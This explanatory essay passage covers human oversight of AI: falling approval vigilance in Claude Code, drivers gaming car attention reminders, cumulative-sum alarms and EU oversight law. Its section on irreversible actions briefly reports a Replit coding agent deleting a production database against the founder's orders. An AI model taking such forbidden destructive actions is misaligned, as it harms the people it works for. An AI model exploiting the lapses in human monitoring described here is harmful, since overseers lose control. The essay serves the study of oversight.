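A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its prediction. Feedback increased the average weight, which makes sense because the AI was usually more accurate than the participants. Feedback also made extreme reactions more common. Participants went further than the AI recommended in 21% of cases with feedback and 8% without, and moved away from its prediction in 7% of cases with feedback and 3% without.

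When feedback showed people that following the AI had made their prediction worse, they gave its next prediction less weight. People without feedback showed no such drop. Feedback therefore raised trust over time but lowered it after a harmful error. This analysis was exploratory and didn't test whether the drop was larger after a longer run of good advice.

A visible error may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. The programming experiment comes closest to showing how checking changes from one output to the next. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when its task came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One of the 12 people in the earlier interviews similarly said that when an AI cited an article that didn't exist, it "snapped me out of it".

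That comparison is weak evidence because the 11 cases came from only six people. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. The share of participants who fixed the silent error ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Over the whole experiment, people fixed silent errors about equally often before and after seeing a visible failure (39% and 40%).

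None of these studies tests the full sequence from missed errors to high expectations to sudden distrust. Jones and colleagues came close in their third experiment, where feedback revealed the model's first error after four correct answers. People still rated that model as more reliable than one that had been wrong every time. But the experiment ended there, so it doesn't show how closely they would have checked the model's next answer. A direct test would keep the AI's error rate fixed, vary how many errors people miss before they see one, then measure their trust and how carefully they check its answers.

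## Reading error runs in deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far lasted less than a day, but an insurance clerk may oversee the same AI for years. Some of the best records of longer use come from programmers who supervise coding agents and drivers who supervise partly automated cars.

### Programmers who approve an agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked most users for permission before each action unless they had turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users turned on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the agent about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer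 users.

Programmers therefore seem to move from checking each action to watching for trouble. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but the extra interruptions don't prove that they watch closely, because programmers who let the agent run have to interrupt it to stop an action they could otherwise have refused to approve. The study also compares different people, and those who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

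When the agent asks for permission, users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so they look critically at some of what it shows them. Approving 97% of requests could be correct if nearly all the actions were harmless.

Anthropic tested how well people catch harmful actions by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

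The fall is consistent with automation complacency, but people who click through requests quickly also see more of them, which could explain part of it. The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it wanted to replace human approval with an automatic check. Even so, if the catch rate were near 13.6%, a user's approval would be almost no evidence that a command is safe. If ten in every ten thousand commands were dangerous, about nine in every ten thousand approved commands would be too.

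*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 reported incidents involving AI agents. In some, people had stopped supervising while the agent was still working as expected. Incident reports can't show how common this is, because nobody reports the occasions when supervision lapsed and nothing went wrong.

### Drivers who learn the reminders

Many new cars can steer and control their speed on a highway while the driver watches the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, lent 29 people a Volvo with such a system for a month. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the drivers ate, groomed themselves or used their phones more often with the system on than off.

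The volunteers drove in three groups because Volvo updated the software during the study. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but its members were already distracted more than 30% of the time. Some people therefore relax as the system builds a good record, but others are relaxed from the start.

Carmakers try to prevent this with reminders. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with a Tesla. If the car detected no hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, then gave stronger warnings, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of stronger warnings fell by 64%, but the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, and drivers spent more time looking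 away from the road around each one. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel, so the drop in stronger warnings was not a sign of better supervision.

A company that measures its clerks' attention by whether they click "reviewed" within a minute could get a similar result.

Drivers' beliefs about their cars can also be wrong in ways that affect supervision. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections, while others switch off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that most drivers think their own system stays on, whether or not it does. Drivers whose systems do stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in tense situations. Most drivers in both groups held the same belief, so the difference probably has more to do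 with what the car had let them do than with their beliefs. These were survey answers, and people may act differently on the road.

Many drivers do take over before the system disengages. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from driver assistance. They then examined 6,206 cases in which the driver wasn't just turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the driver began before the system disengaged. This is partly because pressing the brake is a common way to switch the system off. The recordings also leave out every occasion when a driver should have taken over and didn't.

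The danger can continue after the driver takes over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to a collision was lower in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes two crashes in which driver supervision failed and a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed. Investigators attributed the driver's distraction in one crash to overreliance on the system, but speeding and possibly cannabis also played a part. A single crash can't show how much each factor mattered.

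### A coding agent that seemed to get worse

In March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that it had become forgetful and careless. Many decided that Anthropic had "nerfed" it, meaning deliberately made it weaker. The popular explanation was that the company was rationing scarce computing power, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*. Users had some reason to believe this, since demand had grown very quickly, there had been several outages, and Anthropic had introduced usage limits at peak hours.

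On April 23, Anthropic explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that three changes to the product had caused the trouble.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | It forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices |
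| A new instruction limited the length of its messages | April 16 to April 20 | It wrote worse code |

Users were right that something had changed. Their runs of errors weren't bad luck, and at least some who blamed themselves were wrong to. Muratcan Koylan, who works at Sully.ai, complained that people had made users question the quality of their own work.

The users' theory about motive is harder to judge. The first change fits the theory because less reasoning saves computing power, although Anthropic says its aim was to shorten delays that could make the program appear frozen. The bug doesn't fit, because it made the software reprocess text that it would normally have stored, which used up customers' allowances faster and must have used more computing power. Anthropic also says it never intentionally makes its models worse. Outsiders can't check that claim, but they don't need a hidden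 motive to explain what they saw.

Not all the evidence that people cited at the time shows a decline. Nolan quotes tests by the security company Veracode in which the newest Claude model introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and an older one did so in 51%. These figures compare different models, so they provide little evidence about whether the product got worse between February and April.

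Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but for weeks its own checks didn't reveal the cause. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't form a clear pattern. None of the three changes was in effect between April 10 and April 16, so a user comparing weeks could have seen the agent recover and then get worse again. Many employees used a different version of the program than customers did. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from staff trying to reproduce it, and finding its cause took more than a week.

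The limit on message length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop. A drop that small is hard to distinguish from chance. A company would need about 4,200 independent attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 57%. With a daily test of 50 tasks, the result would typically be off by about 7 percentage points by chance alone.

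A similar episode occurred the year before, between early August and early September 2025, when users complained about Claude's answers and some suspected that Anthropic had restricted the model or quietly replaced it. The Decoder reported that the company had found three faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the software too often chose lower-quality responses. In the worst hour, only 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went wrong, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

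Some users had a much worse experience than that average. Anthropic explained that when the system sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send the same user's follow-up requests there too. One person could therefore get a long run of errors while a colleague saw nothing wrong, and both would have described their experience accurately.

Complaints like these are often mistaken, however. Earlier the same summer, Anthropic announced that a faulty upgrade had made one model worse for 56.5 hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found the announcement notable because reports of a degraded model so often turn out to be unfounded. A provider that receives such complaints every week has some reason to doubt the latest ones at first.

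Good records can help both sides. During the 2026 episode, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, compared 6,852 Claude Code sessions with her earlier results and found a decline. But records alone aren't enough. The blog post *I Was Running Broken AI for 5 Days* describes a user whose software graded every session. The grades showed some sign of the April problem, but the user had not set an alarm on them.

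### Cumulative sum charts

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page described a suitable alarm, the cumulative sum chart, for factories that wanted to notice quickly when a machine started producing defective goods. The insurance clerk could keep one on paper.

Suppose again that a sound AI gets 5% of letters wrong and a faulty one 40%. The clerk starts with a score of 0 and updates it after each letter:

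- For an error, add 2.08.
- For a correct letter, subtract 0.46, but never let the score fall below 0.
- If the score reaches 5, stop and look for a cause.

The two numbers come from the earlier calculation of the odds that the AI is faulty. An error multiplies those odds by 0.40/0.05 = 8, and a correct letter multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. The natural logarithms of these factors are 2.08 and −0.46. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the factors, so the score measures how strongly recent letters point to a fault.

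| Letters | Score after each | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Error, error | 2.08, 4.16 | No |
| Error, error, error | 2.08, 4.16, 6.24 | Yes |
| Error, correct, error, error | 2.08, 1.62, 3.70, 5.78 | Yes |

A rule that requires three errors in a row would miss the last sequence. The chart raises an alarm for any three errors within five letters, but if the score starts at 0, three errors spread over six letters do not trigger it.

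The floor at 0 stops a good record from hiding a new fault. The clerk's first seventeen letters were correct, so without the floor the score would have dropped to −7.8, and the three errors would have raised it only to −1.6. With the floor, the score is still 0 after the seventeenth letter, and the alarm comes at the twentieth.

While the AI is sound, this chart will raise a false alarm by chance about once in every 1,200 letters, which is every six working days for a clerk who checks 200 a day. After the AI breaks, the chart takes nine letters on average to raise an alarm, and three or four of those letters will be wrong.

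Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but the delay longer.

| Threshold | Average letters between false alarms | Average letters from fault to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 1,200 | 9 |
| 7 | About 9,000 | 13 |

The better threshold depends on how often the AI breaks. If it breaks once in 10,000 letters, about eight in nine alarms will be false at a threshold of 5, compared with about half at a threshold of 7. A clerk who gets eight false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them, so the higher threshold could be worth the extra four letters of delay.

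A company can do better by combining its clerks' results. If a hundred clerks each check 200 letters a day and enter the results on one chart, the company can raise the threshold to 12. False alarms would come roughly once every three months, and a fault that affected every clerk would set off the chart after about 22 letters, or half a minute of the office's work. But a combined chart could miss a fault that affected only one clerk, such as a bad server in the 2025 episode, so the company would need separate charts as well.

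The chart is also much slower to catch a mild fault. If the AI's error rate only doubled from 5% to 10%, the clerk would wait about 160 letters for an alarm at a threshold of 5. A clerk who worries about mild faults can use numbers based on a faulty rate of 10%, adding 0.69 for each error and subtracting 0.05 for each correct letter.

Unnoticed errors cause a bigger problem. If the clerk catches only 40% of errors, a faulty AI will appear to get 16% of letters wrong. The original score then tends to fall rather than rise, because 0.16 × 2.08 is less than 0.84 × 0.46, and an alarm takes about 50 letters instead of nine. The clerk could instead base the chart on the error rates they are likely to see, 2% for a sound AI and 16% for a faulty one. An error would still add 2.08, but a letter that looked correct would subtract only 0.15. To do this, the clerk needs to know their own catch rate.

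The chart treats errors as independent as long as the AI's condition stays the same, so a batch of letters on a subject the AI is bad at, such as floods, could also trigger it.

Any method that waits for several errors is unsuitable for serious actions that can't be undone, because the first error can do the damage before anyone responds. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company founder's production database even though the founder had forbidden changes. Wang and colleagues use this and other incidents to argue that what people can do about a failure depends on how much an agent does between the points where they are involved. A chart is better suited to work such as letters, which a clerk can correct before posting them.

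Claude Code's new automatic check combines both approaches. It blocks each action that looks dangerous, and if it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission. The three-in-a-row limit is a rule about runs, much like the clerk's.

### Other remedies and how well they work

A second person can check a random sample of the letters, including ones the clerk has already passed, without seeing the clerk's corrections. If this reviewer finds ten errors and the clerk had also found four of them, the clerk's catch rate is about 40%. If the clerk found six errors in the sample in total, the sample probably contained about 6/0.40 = 15. This estimate assumes that the two people miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, both will miss them, and the AI will look better than it is.

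The second checker can also be a program. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that it had let through. The program also didn't get worse as sessions grew longer. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and errors in a letter can be much subtler. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

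The company can also measure the catch rate by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. If the clerk finds eight of twenty planted errors, the best estimate is 40%, although the true rate could easily be anywhere from 19% to 64%. The company has to remove the planted errors before the letters go out and leave them off the clerk's chart.

Planted errors may also keep people alert. People tend to miss targets that are rare. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer of them after short periods of practice in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. The practice made people readier to report a target rather than sharpening their eyesight, so they would probably raise more false alarms too. After such practice, a clerk might catch more errors but also "correct" more letters that were right.

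Displaying the AI's error rate could help overseers who expect near perfection. In the experiments on streaks, people's predictions did respond to stated success rates. But a displayed rate is useful only while it is accurate, and a clerk may keep believing it after an update changes the AI's actual error rate.

Notices of such updates should make the clerk quicker to suspect a fault. After reading that the company replaced the model overnight, the clerk might put the chance of a fault at 10% rather than 1%. One error would then raise that estimate to 47% instead of 7.5%. A notice may also make people see faults that aren't there, because they start to look for them.

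The Claude Code episode suggests that notices have limits. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning setting in a message inside the program and later added reminders at startup, yet most users left the setting at medium. No notice could have warned them about the bug, since Anthropic didn't know about it. In the 2025 episode, the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not report that engineers had identified the causes until September 12, more than a month after the trouble began.

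When Dreyfuss and Raux made an AI seem less human by presenting it as a black box, fewer people made the related mistake of giving it every task. It is unclear whether the same change would help people read a run of errors.

An AI could also change its behaviour according to how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with members of the public who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

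The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times. The AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy throughout, so showing people a reliable confidence figure with each answer doesn't stop trust from distorting their decisions.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI give reasons for its answer when users' trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This led to up to 38% fewer wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI and improved the accuracy of final decisions by up to 20%. Those figures are the best results from the settings tested. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but didn't help people who trusted the AI too little. Each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public.

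The method would be hard to use at work because it depended on people rating their trust after every problem, and attempts to infer trust from their behaviour weren't accurate enough. It could also do harm if the clerk's trust fell because the AI had really broken, since the AI would respond by arguing for its wrong answers. A system that adapts to trust therefore needs a separate measure of how often the AI is right.

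### Who keeps watch, and what EU law requires

The clerk can't do all of this alone. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who correct individual outputs as they appear, people who follow the system's performance over time, and people who enforce laws and contracts. The clerk belongs to the first group, but producing a combined chart and drawing a random sample are jobs for the second. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A clerk who must approve two hundred letters and can't find out which were wrong is in that position.

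The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, notice problems, disregard its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they knew they were being evaluated.

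The Act lists pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not drafting letters about car claims. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, the oversight duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duty to no later than December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.
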